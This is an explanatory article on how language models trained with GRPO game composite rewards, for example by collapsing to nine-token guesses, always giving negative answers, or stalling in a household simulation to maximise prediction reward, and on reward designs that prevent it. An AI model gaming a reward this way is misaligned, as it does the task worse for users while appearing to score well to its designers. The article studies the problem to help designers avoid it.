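# How language-model controllers game rewards for format and timing, and how reward designs prevent it

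## What is a composite reward, and what does it mean to game one?

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring its outputs and making the high-scoring ones more likely. The score is often a composite reward, which is the sum of several parts. One part measures whether the model did the task, and the others add smaller amounts for a tidy format, a short answer, a fast program or a well-timed reply. When this works, the model does the task and keeps to the format as well. But the smaller rewards are often easier to get than the large one, and a model can learn to game the composite reward by collecting them while doing the task worse, which is a form of reward hacking.

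### One prompt, several attempts

When a language model receives a prompt, such as a multiple-choice question about gene editing, it writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one at random according to those probabilities. The policy is the rule that turns the text so far into those probabilities. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) equates the policy with the language model itself, each token with an action, and the complete response with an episode. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can produce different responses on different tries. Each try, from the prompt to the end of the response, is called a rollout.

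In *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs*, Yin, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained several small open models on questions of this kind, extracted from a decade of messages on a researchers' mailing list. The model wrote four rollouts per question. A simple rule gave each rollout 2 points for the correct option and 1 point for an explanation followed by an answer, both inside the required tags. A rollout could therefore earn 3 points (right and well formed), 2 (right, but without a proper explanation section), 1 (well formed but wrong) or 0.

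The scores then have to become a change in the model. Yin and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The standard earlier method trained a second network to estimate how much reward the model could expect. GRPO drops that network and compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

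Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, μ is the group's mean reward, σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread around the mean, and Aᵢ is the rollout's advantage. Suppose the four responses to the gene-editing question earn 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. The mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation about 1.12, so the advantages are roughly +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The update makes the tokens of the first two responses more likely and those of the last two less likely, with the strongest effect on the first and last responses. GRPO limits the update by removing the incentive to change a token's probability beyond a set ratio, and a penalty grows as the model drifts away from a reference copy of itself.

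GRPO's advantage formula uses only the total reward, so it treats a point for tags the same as a point for the answer. As Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, GRPO also applies one advantage to every token of a response, regardless of which tokens earned it. They also note that when all rollouts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the model. The model therefore learns from differences in reward within a group, whatever causes them.

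### Why designers add terms

The primary term is the part of the reward that measures the task itself, and every other part is an auxiliary term. In the gene-editing example, the 2 points for the correct option are the primary term. The 1 point for tags is a format term, which is an auxiliary term that rewards the form of the output.

Format terms help a checking program find the answer it has to grade. They became common after *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's account of how it trained a reasoning model. The accuracy term compared mathematical answers with known solutions and ran code against tests. The format term rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between tags, which kept the reasoning separate from the answer and open to inspection. The two terms had equal weight. With 16 rollouts per question and no worked human examples, the model's single-try accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics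 competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Even a heavily weighted format term therefore does not by itself spoil training.

Other auxiliary terms answer to cost and to users. Long responses consume computation, and slow programs waste it. Readers want text in one language and in a suitable style. Yang and colleagues list published terms for response length, format, style, grammar and step-by-step progress. Shen and colleagues cite Kimi k1.5, a model whose developers added a length term to the reward with an explicit weight. The usual recipe is a fixed weighted sum:

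R = w₀P + w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + …

P is the primary term, each X is an auxiliary term, and the designer sets each weight w by hand. Giving the auxiliary terms a small weight may not be enough to prevent gaming, because GRPO's division by σ can cancel much of the reduction.

These extra signals carry a risk. A reward based only on a correct final answer gives the model little to learn from on hard problems, but it offers few ways to cheat. Yang and colleagues argue that each added term gives the policy a new way to exploit the reward.

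### Models that decide what happens next

A language-model controller is a language model, or a small policy steering one, whose outputs decide what a system does next and when. Gaming a reward has more serious consequences in a controller than in a model that only writes text for a person to read.

Many controllers choose tool calls. The model writes a command, such as a web search or a click, and software runs it and adds the result to the text from which the model chooses its next command. One rollout may contain dozens of commands, and designers often reward correct command syntax as well as the final result.

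*MMDuet2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a controller that decides when to speak during live video. At every turn it receives a new segment of video and writes either a reply or "NO REPLY". *SHUSH* (Liang, Homsi and Datta, 2026) describes its reward as a sum of four terms. The largest, with weight 3, rewards good answers given early in the stretch of video where an answer belongs. The other three penalise repeated content (weight 2), replies outside those stretches (0.5) and repeated openings (2). Because the largest term combines the quality of an answer with its timing, the terms of a reward cannot always be neatly divided into primary and auxiliary.

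Controllers can also steer a machine or another model. *Discrete Action Space as a Prerequisite for GRPO Convergence* (Filatov, Fedorov and Filatova, 2026) used a language model with half a billion parameters to fly a simulated quadrotor. In one version the model wrote velocities as numbers. In another it picked one of five labels, such as "cruise" or "brake", 2.5 times a second, and each label set the parameters of a conventional flight controller that ran ten times as fast. Four of the reward's seven terms concerned reaching the target, and the other three covered jerky motion, alignment and idling. Yin and colleagues trained a simpler controller, a router that reads a question and selects which of four specialist models should answer it. Its reward was +1 if the chosen specialist was right and −1 if not. This reward is not composite, so the router has no other term that is easier to satisfy.

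Even a model that only answers questions controls when it stops. Its response ends when it emits an end-of-sequence token or hits a length limit, so the length depends on the policy, and a reward for brevity influences when the model learns to stop.

### Two meanings of timing

A timing term rewards the model based on either when it acts or how long it takes. The right time to act depends on events outside the model. For example, a video assistant should speak when the relevant event occurs. OmniPro, one benchmark that Liang and colleagues used, counts a reply as matching an event if it falls within 3 seconds of it. Replying too early or too late is an error, and for most of a video the assistant should stay silent. Each needless reply distracts the user, uses computation, and may reduce their trust.

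Duration, measured in tokens or running time, has no such target; other things equal, a shorter answer or a faster program is better. The easiest way to minimise duration is to do nothing or to guess. A reward can also depend on duration without a separate term for it. If the designer discounts later rewards, a correct answer is worth less at the end of a long response than at the end of a short one. Yang and colleagues report that nearly all language-model training leaves this discount off.

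A single system can do well on duration but badly on choosing when to speak, as when an assistant replies quickly but does so at every turn.

### Hacking and honest trade-offs

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the failure its first formal definition. Let J₁(π) be the average total reward that policy π earns under the training reward, and J₂(π) what it earns under the true reward, meaning what the designer actually wants. The two rewards are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

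J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, moving from π to π′ raises the training score but makes the real result worse. Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, whose owner values each clean room equally. If the training reward counts only the attic, the robot scores higher by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer to have those two clean. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, there is no such reversal, even though it still leaves out the kitchen.

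This definition is strict because it counts a reward as hackable if a bad move exists anywhere, whether or not training would make it. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies that act with some randomness, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy identically or one rates all policies equally. For finite sets of policies, harmless simplifications of a reward do exist under a mild condition, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added when it corrected their second theorem. A language model's probabilities vary continuously, so it is closer to the first case. Almost any composite reward is therefore hackable in theory, and the practical question is which ones are hacked in training.

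Laidlaw and colleagues, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), define reward hacking differently. They require the training reward to correlate with the true reward in the behaviour of a base policy, and they count optimisation as hacking only when it leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. The choice of baseline can change what counts as hacking. Suppose a model solves 30% of problems before training, 40% after training on a composite reward, and 60% after training on correctness alone. If the composite reward ranks the 40% model above the 60% model and the designer cares only about correctness, the two rewards meet the condition of Skalse and colleagues. Under Laidlaw's definition, the 40% model is not a case of hacking, because it solves more problems than the model did before training.

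A fall in task performance can be an accepted trade-off rather than reward hacking, and DeepSeek saw both in one project. To stop its model from mixing English and Chinese, it added a reward term equal to the share of words in the target language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, mathematics scores held up and coding scores fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people preferred the readable text. It also trained with a learned reward model, a network that predicts which responses people find helpful. That reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell, which DeepSeek called reward hacking.

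Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) make this distinction exact for a sum of two terms in *Multi-Reward Hacking*. One of their models, Qwen3-1.7B, had to find the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21. With a reward for correctness only, it reasoned for 205 tokens and answered 4, which is right. With an equal reward added for any response under 200 tokens, it wrote 8 tokens and answered 1. Under the summed reward, both responses earn one point, the first for being correct and the second for being short.

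Whether the second response is a hack depends on what the designer values. In the simplest version of the model, no response can be both short and right. A worked answer is right with probability ρ, and a guess is always short but never right. If only correctness matters, a shift to guessing is hacking whenever ρ is above zero. If the designer values a right answer at wₚ and a short one at a smaller amount wₐ, the shift is hacking only when ρ × wₚ is greater than wₐ. With values of 0.9 and 0.1 and a model that succeeds nine times in ten, the worked answer is worth 0.81 and the guess 0.1, so the shift is hacking. With values of 0.6 and 0.4 and a model that succeeds half the time, the worked answer is worth 0.3 and the guess 0.4, so the shift is not hacking.

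The outputs and training curves could be identical in both cases, because the designer's real values never enter the computation. Only a separate measurement of the task can reveal the difference. The computation includes one point that the model can earn every time by being brief and another that it earns only when its reasoning succeeds. Li and colleagues prove that, in their theoretical model, treating the two points equally drives the policy towards the one it can always earn.

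## Why does training favour the term that is easier to earn?

The proof by Li and colleagues uses a model small enough to work through by hand. In this model, a composite reward ranks a nearly useless behaviour above a useful one because of how its two terms are added, even though each term measures exactly what the designer intended.

### A model with three actions

The model covers a single prompt and a policy that chooses among three actions. One is a worked attempt at the task. Another is a shortcut that aims only at the auxiliary term. The third achieves nothing and earns nothing. In the brevity example, the worked attempt is a written-out solution and the shortcut is a bare guess. Each term is either satisfied or not, and two numbers, η (eta) and ρ (rho), set the odds:

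| Action | Both terms | Primary only | Auxiliary only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | η | 0 | 1 − η | 0 |
| Worked attempt | η | (1 − η)ρ | 0 | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |

The compatibility of the terms, η, is the probability that one response satisfies both. In the remaining cases, a worked attempt succeeds at the task with probability ρ. The shortcut therefore always earns the auxiliary term and earns the primary term with probability η. The worked attempt earns the primary term with probability η + (1 − η)ρ and the auxiliary term with probability η.

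If η = 0.1, ρ = 0.9 and the reward is the average of the two terms, the shortcut earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 and the worked attempt earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.505. The shortcut earns more even though it does the task only 10% of the time, compared with 91% for the worked attempt.

Both actions earn the full reward equally often, so the difference comes from the other cases, where the shortcut always earns half the reward and the worked attempt earns half only nine times in ten. In general, the shortcut earns (1 − η)(1 − ρ) × d more on average, where d is the extra reward for satisfying one term instead of none. This is positive whenever η and ρ are both below 1, so even a model that succeeds at 99% of its worked attempts would earn slightly more by taking the shortcut.

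Theorem 1 extends this result from the average to every symmetric rule, meaning one that gives the same reward when the values of the two terms are swapped. The rule must also give a higher reward for satisfying one term than for satisfying neither, and at least as high a reward for satisfying both as for satisfying one. Under any such rule, with η and ρ below 1, GRPO drives the probability of the shortcut to 1. This holds for any group size, any step size, and any starting policy that gives every action some probability.

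Training favours the shortcut because its average advantage is higher, whatever the policy currently does. Its higher average reward does not quite prove this, since GRPO trains on advantages, which it divides by the spread of rewards in each group. But with the other rollouts held fixed, raising one rollout's reward never lowers its advantage. The outcomes of the two actions can also be paired so that the shortcut's reward is always equal or higher, because either both earn the full reward, or the shortcut earns its single point while the worked attempt sometimes misses it.

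The shortcut can start to take over late in training. The size of an action's update depends on both its average advantage and how often the policy picks it, so a common action can gain ground on a rarer one with a higher average advantage. Li and colleagues computed the average updates for groups of eight, using the values of η and ρ above and a policy that started with 45% worked attempts, 5% shortcuts and 50% useless responses. Worked attempts became more common at first because they earned more reward than useless responses, so early measurements would have shown task performance improving. Once few useless responses remained, worked attempts were compared mainly with shortcuts and became less common. The shortcut reached 99% after about 10,000 updates.

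### When the takeover is an acceptable trade

The earlier test for hacking, which compares ρ × wₚ with wₐ, still holds when some responses can satisfy both terms. Moving from worked attempts to shortcuts then loses

(1 − η)(ρ × wₚ − wₐ).

The overlap η changes the size of the loss but not its sign. With ρ = 0.9, the designer would gain only if they valued brevity more than nine-tenths as much as correctness, which few people would do for mathematics.

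Giving up some accuracy for brevity can be reasonable for a weak model. In one run, Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on problems of which it could initially solve about 6%. Training on correctness alone raised this to 20.1%. When they added an equal reward for brevity, its answers shrank to a median of 8 tokens, but 17.2% were still correct. Fitting the three-action model to these figures gives a ρ of about 0.035. A user who valued brevity even a twentieth as much as correctness would be better off with the short guesses.

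### The mathematics experiments

The main experiments trained the open models Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on hard problems from the Big-Math mathematics collection. Each run lasted 500 steps, with responses capped at 512 tokens and no penalty for drifting from the original model. The primary term rewarded a correct final answer. In one set of runs, the auxiliary term rewarded any response under 200 tokens, a limit a practitioner might plausibly set. In the other, it rewarded any negative final answer, which imitates a flaw in a grading program. The correct answer is negative for about 5% of the problems, so η is close to zero in those runs.

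Li and colleagues compared several ways of combining the terms:

- The additive rule averages them.
- The AND rule pays only when a response satisfies both.
- The Lagrangian rule adds the auxiliary term with a weight that rises while fewer than half of the responses satisfy it and falls once more than half do.
- PG-OT scores each response by its distance from the best trade-offs in its group.
- Dr.GRPO uses the additive reward but skips the division by the group's standard deviation.
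- MO-GRPO standardises each term separately before adding.

The table gives pass@4, the share of 1,498 held-out problems for which at least one of four responses was right. For the brevity runs, it also gives the mean response length in tokens. Differences of about 0.02 are within the noise.

| Training reward | Brevity, 1.7B | Brevity, 4B | Negative, 1.7B | Negative, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.140 (479 tokens) | 0.076 (497) | 0.140 | 0.076 |
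| Correctness only | 0.481 (328) | 0.634 (310) | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Additive | 0.138 (9) | 0.220 (9) | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| AND | 0.142 (9) | 0.219 (9) | 0.387 | 0.051 |
| Lagrangian | 0.140 (9) | 0.222 (9) | 0.035 | 0.040 |
| PG-OT | 0.151 (9) | 0.203 (9) | 0.032 | 0.040 |
| Dr.GRPO | 0.174 (29) | 0.212 (9) | 0.036 | 0.039 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.151 (9) | 0.217 (9) | 0.033 | 0.021 |

Under the additive brevity reward, both models ended up writing a bare answer template of about nine tokens. The 4B model was right 20.7% of the time with one try and only 22.0% with four, so repeated tries must have produced nearly the same answers. Under the additive reward for negative answers, over 99% of final answers were negative and almost none were right.

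The collapsed 4B model still beat the original model on the brevity runs, 0.220 to 0.076. The original model's responses averaged 497 tokens under a 512-token cap, so many were presumably cut off before reaching an answer. This run would not count as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, which compares a trained policy with the base policy. Correctness-only training is a more informative comparison because it shows what the same model could learn from the same problems. Relative to that baseline, the brevity reward reduced pass@4 by about two-thirds.

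The collapsed models also earned a higher reward, so poor optimisation does not explain the result. After correctness-only training, the 4B model was right on 50.3% of single tries and brief on 19.9%, which would score 0.35 under the additive rule. The collapsed model was right on 20.7% and brief on all of them, for a score of 0.60. The version that Li and colleagues trained with a gated reward learned to write short solutions that were often correct, but even it would have scored only 0.57 under the additive rule.

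Theorem 1 does not cover two of the failures, because they occurred under the AND rule, which gives no reward for the auxiliary term alone. The rule also gives no reward for a correct answer longer than 200 tokens, and the original models almost never wrote answers that were both short and correct. The worked solutions they could already produce therefore earned no reward, which probably explains why the models settled on guesses that were sometimes right. When the auxiliary term required a negative answer, the rule could reward only the 5% of problems whose true answer is negative. The smaller model still learned some mathematics, but the larger one collapsed.

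The Lagrangian result is more worrying because it suggests that a run is hard to rescue halfway. Once more than half of the responses were brief, the auxiliary weight fell to zero within about twenty steps, and training continued on correctness alone, but the models did not recover. GRPO can reinforce only what the policy samples, and a policy that writes nine tokens every time no longer samples worked solutions.

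A few combinations avoided the collapse. A rule that ignored the auxiliary term in a random half of the groups kept the 4B model's accuracy under the negative-answer reward, though it failed in the other three cases. Llama-3.1-8B, under a 128-token threshold and the additive rule, learned to reason briefly within the window and kept more than half of its answers correct. Lowering the auxiliary term's weight usually delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Larger models could also fail. Qwen3-30B-A3B matched the same model trained only for correctness for most of the negative-answer run, then fell from around 70% correct to 4.4%. With a 512-token brevity threshold, it alternated between very short and longer answers and finished at 57.9%, compared with 70.8% for correctness alone. Li and colleagues also saw the general pattern when they rewarded programs for running fast.

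### How far the simple model carries

The three-action model assumes yes-or-no rewards, one decision per response and a single prompt, and it leaves out GRPO's clipping. It describes where training ends up, but a run of ordinary length may not get there. The drift is very slow when η or ρ is close to 1. With η = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, one calculation needed a million updates.

In practice, length penalties are often graded rather than yes-or-no. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained Qwen3-1.7B with a length penalty. The reward was one point for a correct answer, minus a penalty proportional to length, which reached 0.3 at the 8,192-token limit and applied to right and wrong answers alike. After 400 steps, the model's average response on the MATH-500 benchmark had shrunk from 5,553 tokens to 3,279, and accuracy had fallen only from 88.8% to 86.8%. By step 1,200,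 responses averaged 561 tokens and accuracy had fallen to 68.0%.

The ranking argument does not explain the collapse well. Applied to the benchmark figures, the reward formula gives the step-400 model roughly 0.75 and the collapsed model roughly 0.66, so training seems to have moved the model from a higher-reward policy to a lower-reward one. This is only an estimate, because the benchmark problems were not the training problems, but it suggests that GRPO's rescaling within groups can do damage separately from any flaw in how the reward ranks policies.

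Lee and colleagues also argue that yes-or-no length thresholds are immune to the collapse they studied, because the reward changes with length only at the threshold. If this is read as a general guarantee, the 200-token runs are a counterexample. GRPO compares sampled responses rather than using the slope of the reward with respect to length, so a group with one response on each side of the threshold is enough to push the policy towards the shorter one.

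The position of the threshold matters more. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave equal weight to correctness and to staying under 4,000 tokens. Their models earned almost the full length reward within about 100 steps, and correctness dipped during that time, as the theory would predict. Correctness then recovered much of the loss, and no model ended up giving bare guesses. Before training, 26% of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model's responses on MATH were over the limit, and its accuracy there hardly changed, from 93.6% to 94.1%. On AIME, where 86% of its responses were over the limit before training, accuracy fell from 55.4% to 50.2%.

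A generous limit corresponds to a high η. If most correct solutions fit under the limit, a policy devoted entirely to satisfying it can still solve most problems, so the theorem's outcome does little harm. Liu and colleagues also used a different training recipe from Li and colleagues, so the limit may not explain the whole difference.

### When a format term is harmless

The model assumes that a worked attempt earns only the primary term, so the two terms conflict. Many format terms do not create this conflict, because a language model can put a long solution between the required tags as easily as a guess.

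To see what changes, let a worked attempt satisfy the primary term with probability p and the auxiliary term with probability q, and let the shortcut do so with probabilities p′ and q′. With weights wₚ and wₐ, the worked attempt's lead in average reward is

wₚ(p − p′) − wₐ(q′ − q).

The first part is what the worked attempt gains by doing the task more often. The second is what it loses by satisfying the auxiliary term less often. If every serious attempt can satisfy the format without doing worse on the task, then q = q′ = 1 and the second part disappears. Suppose worked attempts are right half the time, guesses are right a tenth of the time, and both are always well formed. With equal weights of 1, the worked attempt earns 1.5 on average and the guess 1.1. If the format term counts ten times as much, they earn 10.5 and 10.1. No weight on the format term can reverse the order of these averages.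 The pairing argument behind Theorem 1 now favours the worked attempt, so GRPO's division by the spread does not reverse the order either.

A guess can earn more than a worked attempt when working through the task makes the format harder to satisfy. Suppose long solutions often hit the token limit before the closing tag, so that only half of the worked attempts are well formed. With equal weights, a worked attempt then earns 0.5 for format + 0.5 for correctness = 1.0 on average, less than the guess's 1.1. The format term is harmless if worked attempts lose no format reward and the model does the task better by working through it than by guessing.

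This fits the many training runs in which accuracy and format rise together, including DeepSeek-R1's, which weighted the two terms equally. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to call software tools, they rewarded both correct calls and correct format. Ordinary GRPO raised average accuracy on a function-calling benchmark from 17.9% to 30.2%, and the share of correctly formatted outputs from 4.7% to 76.3%.

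Format is not always the easier term. On the same task, *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) found that the correctness reward levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, while the format reward stayed near zero until correctness had almost stopped rising. *SAW* also describes training a model to summarise Reddit posts with separate scores out of ten for quality and conciseness. Quality rose from 7.3 to 8.7 and conciseness from 7.4 to 9.5. The two terms conflicted little because a good summary is supposed to be short.

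Sometimes the format helps with the task itself. The agents in *Agent World Model* (2026) act by calling tools, so a malformed call is an invalid action. The paper reports that without a reward for correct format at each step, more than 20% of calls were still malformed after 50 training steps, and task completion levelled off below 40%. With the reward, errors quickly became rare and more tasks succeeded, so raising q also raised p.

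Studies that remove the format term from otherwise identical training have found mixed results. In *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026), removing it lowered average accuracy on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in eleven languages, from 75.9% to 71.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 64.7% to 61.6% for a 3-billion-parameter model. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) trained a model to judge other models' answers. Without the format term, the model's agreement with the reference judgements fell from 49.7% to 42.9% on one benchmark and from 79.7% to 77.9% on another, but rose by 2.7 and 1.6 points on two others. These results don't suggest that an ordinary format term usually ruins training, but they are averages over whole benchmarks and could hide harm on the hardest prompts.

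Those prompts are the remaining danger. If the model cannot solve a problem, a worked attempt and a guess are equally likely to be right, so p = p′ and the first part of the formula also disappears. A well-formed attempt and a well-formed guess then earn the same reward. Li and colleagues prove that in such a tie, the average GRPO update favours whichever action the policy already chooses more often, until that action takes over. When they simulated individual groups from an exact tie, chance determined which action took over, and each did so in about half of the runs.

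On a problem the model cannot solve, guessing and long attempts earn the same reward if both include the closing tag. If the token limit cuts off even a few long attempts before that tag, guessing earns a higher average reward, and there are no correct answers to offset the difference. Because the same parameters produce the responses to every prompt, the model may also start guessing on problems it could have solved.

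## Why does lowering the weight of the easy term often fail?

Under GRPO, lowering the weight of an auxiliary term that is too easy to satisfy has the least effect on hard prompts, where it is needed most. To compute advantages, GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within each group. If no rollout in a group solves the task, all of that spread may come from the auxiliary term, and the division then cancels the reduction in its weight.

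### A group of four

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and correct formatting earns a further w points. The model writes four rollouts for a hard problem. All four are wrong, and two are well formatted. With w = 0.1, the rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.05, so subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. With w = 0.001, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.0005, so the advantages are the same even though the weight is a hundred times smaller.

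In a second group, one of the two well-formatted rollouts is also correct. With w = 0.1, the rewards are 1.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, so their mean is 0.3 and their standard deviation is about 0.46.

| Group | Rollout | Advantage, w = 0.1 | Advantage, w = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong | Well formatted (two) | +1 | +1 |
| All wrong | Badly formatted (two) | −1 | −1 |
| One correct | Correct, well formatted | +1.73 | +1.73 |
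| One correct | Wrong, well formatted | −0.43 | −0.576 |
| One correct | Wrong, badly formatted (two) | −0.65 | −0.578 |

If even one rollout answers correctly, the weight w works as the designer intended. The wrong but well-formatted rollout then has a negative advantage, which would be positive only if w were above 0.5. As w falls, the gap between its advantage and that of the badly formatted rollouts shrinks from about 0.22 to 0.002.

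The first group is an all-fail group, in which no rollout succeeds at the task. Every rollout earns the same task reward C, so rollout i earns C + wXᵢ, where Xᵢ is its format score. Subtracting the mean removes C and leaves w(Xᵢ − X̄). The standard deviation of the rewards is w times the standard deviation of X, so dividing by it removes w as well. Software usually adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If that constant is one millionth, the designer would have to lower w to about two millionths to halve the advantages in this group.

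All-fail groups are common on hard problems. If a model solves a problem one time in twenty, every rollout fails in 81% of groups of four and 66% of groups of eight. The weight also cancels when every rollout is correct, but then the update can favour only correct responses. A gate withholds the auxiliary reward when the task fails, so an all-fail group has no reward differences to amplify.

### How low would the weight have to be?

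Li and colleagues modeled a worked attempt competing with a shortcut and calculated how large the auxiliary weight can be, as a fraction of the primary weight, before training ends at the shortcut. They assumed that no response could satisfy both terms and used groups of eight. The table shows their results.

| Success rate of worked attempts | No division by the standard deviation | GRPO, starting with 85% worked attempts | GRPO, starting with 60% shortcuts |
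|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | any below 1 | any below 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | none found |

The division makes training more tolerant of a high auxiliary weight on easy problems, but as problems get harder, the range of safe weights shrinks and then disappears. At a success rate of 0.2, the shortcut took over from either starting point even when the auxiliary weight was a thousandth of the primary weight. Training sets usually mix easy and hard problems under a single auxiliary weight, so the hardest problems determine whether that weight is safe.

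The results of the mathematics experiments mostly matched this calculation. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with an auxiliary reward for negative answers, trying auxiliary weights from 0.1 to 0.5. With lower weights, the model took longer to shift to negative answers, but every run ended with nearly all answers negative and only 2–3% correct. Training on correctness alone reached 31% accuracy.

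They also trained both model sizes with each auxiliary reward, weighting correctness at 0.9 and the auxiliary reward at 0.1. Of the four runs, only Qwen3-4B with the negative-answer reward avoided gaming the auxiliary reward. It solved 61.6% of held-out problems within four tries, close to the 63.4% it reached when trained on correctness alone, and gave negative answers only about as often as it should. With the brevity reward, the same model gave nine-token responses and solved 21.3% of the problems. The smaller model solved 20.2% with the brevity reward and 4.0% with the negative-answer reward.

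The exception may have occurred because the larger model learned to solve problems before it had sampled many negative answers. Only 0.5% of its answers were negative at the start, and it learned the mathematics faster than the smaller model, which would have left fewer all-fail groups. This explanation is untested. Either way, the designer could not have predicted that a weight of 0.1 would be safe for one model and one auxiliary term but not for the others.

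Liu and colleagues varied the weight of their easier term, the 4,000-token limit. Under GRPO, lowering the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long responses on AIME by less than half a percentage point. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly increased that share. Their own method, which keeps weights from cancelling inside a group, showed the same pattern, so cancellation cannot be the whole explanation. If a model can meet a limit without doing much worse at the task, it will do so even for a small reward.

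### A tiny reward in a household simulation

The clearest demonstration of cancelling comes from agents that act over many steps. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained Qwen3 models in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The model had up to 50 steps per episode and earned 10 points for completing the task or none for failing.

Since success was rare, Wang added a reward for predicting the next observation. At every step, the model stated where it would be, whether objects would be visible and what state a container would be in. A program compared this with what happened next and gave it a score Φ between 0 and 1. The reward at step t was

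λ(Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁),

with the weight λ set to 0.1. Over an episode the intermediate scores cancel, leaving λ times the last score minus the first. The prediction term could therefore change an episode's total by at most 0.1, or 1% of the reward for success.

It still ruined training. The 4-billion-parameter model's success rate rose to 34.4% by step 25, began to fall around step 45 and reached zero at step 85. By the end, its predictions were fully accurate, but every episode ran to the 50-step limit without completing the task. The 1.7- and 8-billion-parameter models ended the same way. The paper's title refers to the puzzle that an agent that minimises surprise should prefer to sit in a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens.

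Wang explains the collapse with a general result about all-fail groups. Let sᵢ be the prediction score that rollout i accumulates, and pᵢ its penalties for invalid actions. Its total reward is then C + λsᵢ − pᵢ. If the spread of λs is much larger than both the spread of the penalties and the small constant in the denominator, the advantage approaches

(sᵢ − s̄) / σₛ,

where σₛ is the standard deviation of s. This expression does not contain λ. If the penalties dominate instead, the advantage depends on them alone, and λ is again absent. The weight matters only when the two spreads are of similar size. Lowering λ far enough would therefore hand control of the group to another auxiliary term.

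The software pooled all the steps of the four rollouts, up to 200 values, to compute the mean and standard deviation. This made the amplification stronger, because one unusual step could receive an advantage of up to about 14. In all-fail groups, Wang measured advantages of 5 to 9 in either direction, compared with about 0.1 without dividing by the standard deviation. As the policy drifted towards predictable situations, it completed fewer tasks, which produced more all-fail groups. In a run with groups of eight, all the groups were eventually all-fail.

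Wang then repeated the training with λ at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. All three runs ended with a success rate of 0% or 1%, and the size of the advantages showed no trend. The policy also collapsed with larger groups of 8 and 16.

The next table compares several changes to the 4-billion-parameter run. Each figure is the average success rate over the last six checks during training.

| Training | Success |
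|---|---|
| GRPO, no prediction reward | 49.5% |
| GRPO with prediction reward | 1.0% |
| The same, ignoring all-fail groups | 39.6% |
| The same, without division by the standard deviation | 51.6% |
| No prediction reward and no division | 52.6% |

Removing the division was enough to restore normal performance. Ignoring all-fail groups also prevented the collapse, but it discarded between 23% and 77% of the samples at each step and left success about ten points below normal. Most of these variants were run only once, and each average has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the differences among 49.5%, 51.6% and 52.6% are too small to interpret. These results show no benefit from the prediction reward, even when it did no harm.

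The fix has to come early. When Wang removed the division 70 steps after a policy had stopped succeeding, the amplified advantages disappeared but success stayed at zero. Gradually lowering λ to zero failed in the same way if success had already begun to decline. A faster schedule, which removed the prediction reward while success was still rising, ended at 40.1% success.

This can also happen when a group does not fail completely. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the model earns partial credit for a product that nearly matches the request, so no group fails completely. With the full catalogue, a model trained on the prediction reward performed about as well as ordinary GRPO for about 60 steps and then collapsed. Wang attributes the collapse to task scores within a group being so similar that the prediction reward supplied most of the spread in reward.

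The weight did matter in one further experiment. Wang trained the 8-billion-parameter model on the same prediction task with supervised learning, using the correct text directly instead of a reward, so the signal never passed through GRPO's division. One run at full weight fell to zero success and stayed there, while a run with the same seed at half weight reached 65.1%. This is only one pair of runs, but halving the weight had an effect that a tenfold cut in the reward did not.

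### Does removing the division solve the problem?

Dr.GRPO, which skips the division, collapsed in the mathematics experiments of Li and colleagues, who gave the two terms equal weight. Under their theory, an auxiliary weight without the division is safe only if it is below the success rate of worked attempts, which an equal weight never is. The collapse therefore does not contradict the ALFWorld result, where the prediction reward was tiny compared with the reward for success. Li and colleagues did not test a small auxiliary weight without the division in their mathematics runs, although their theory recommends it.

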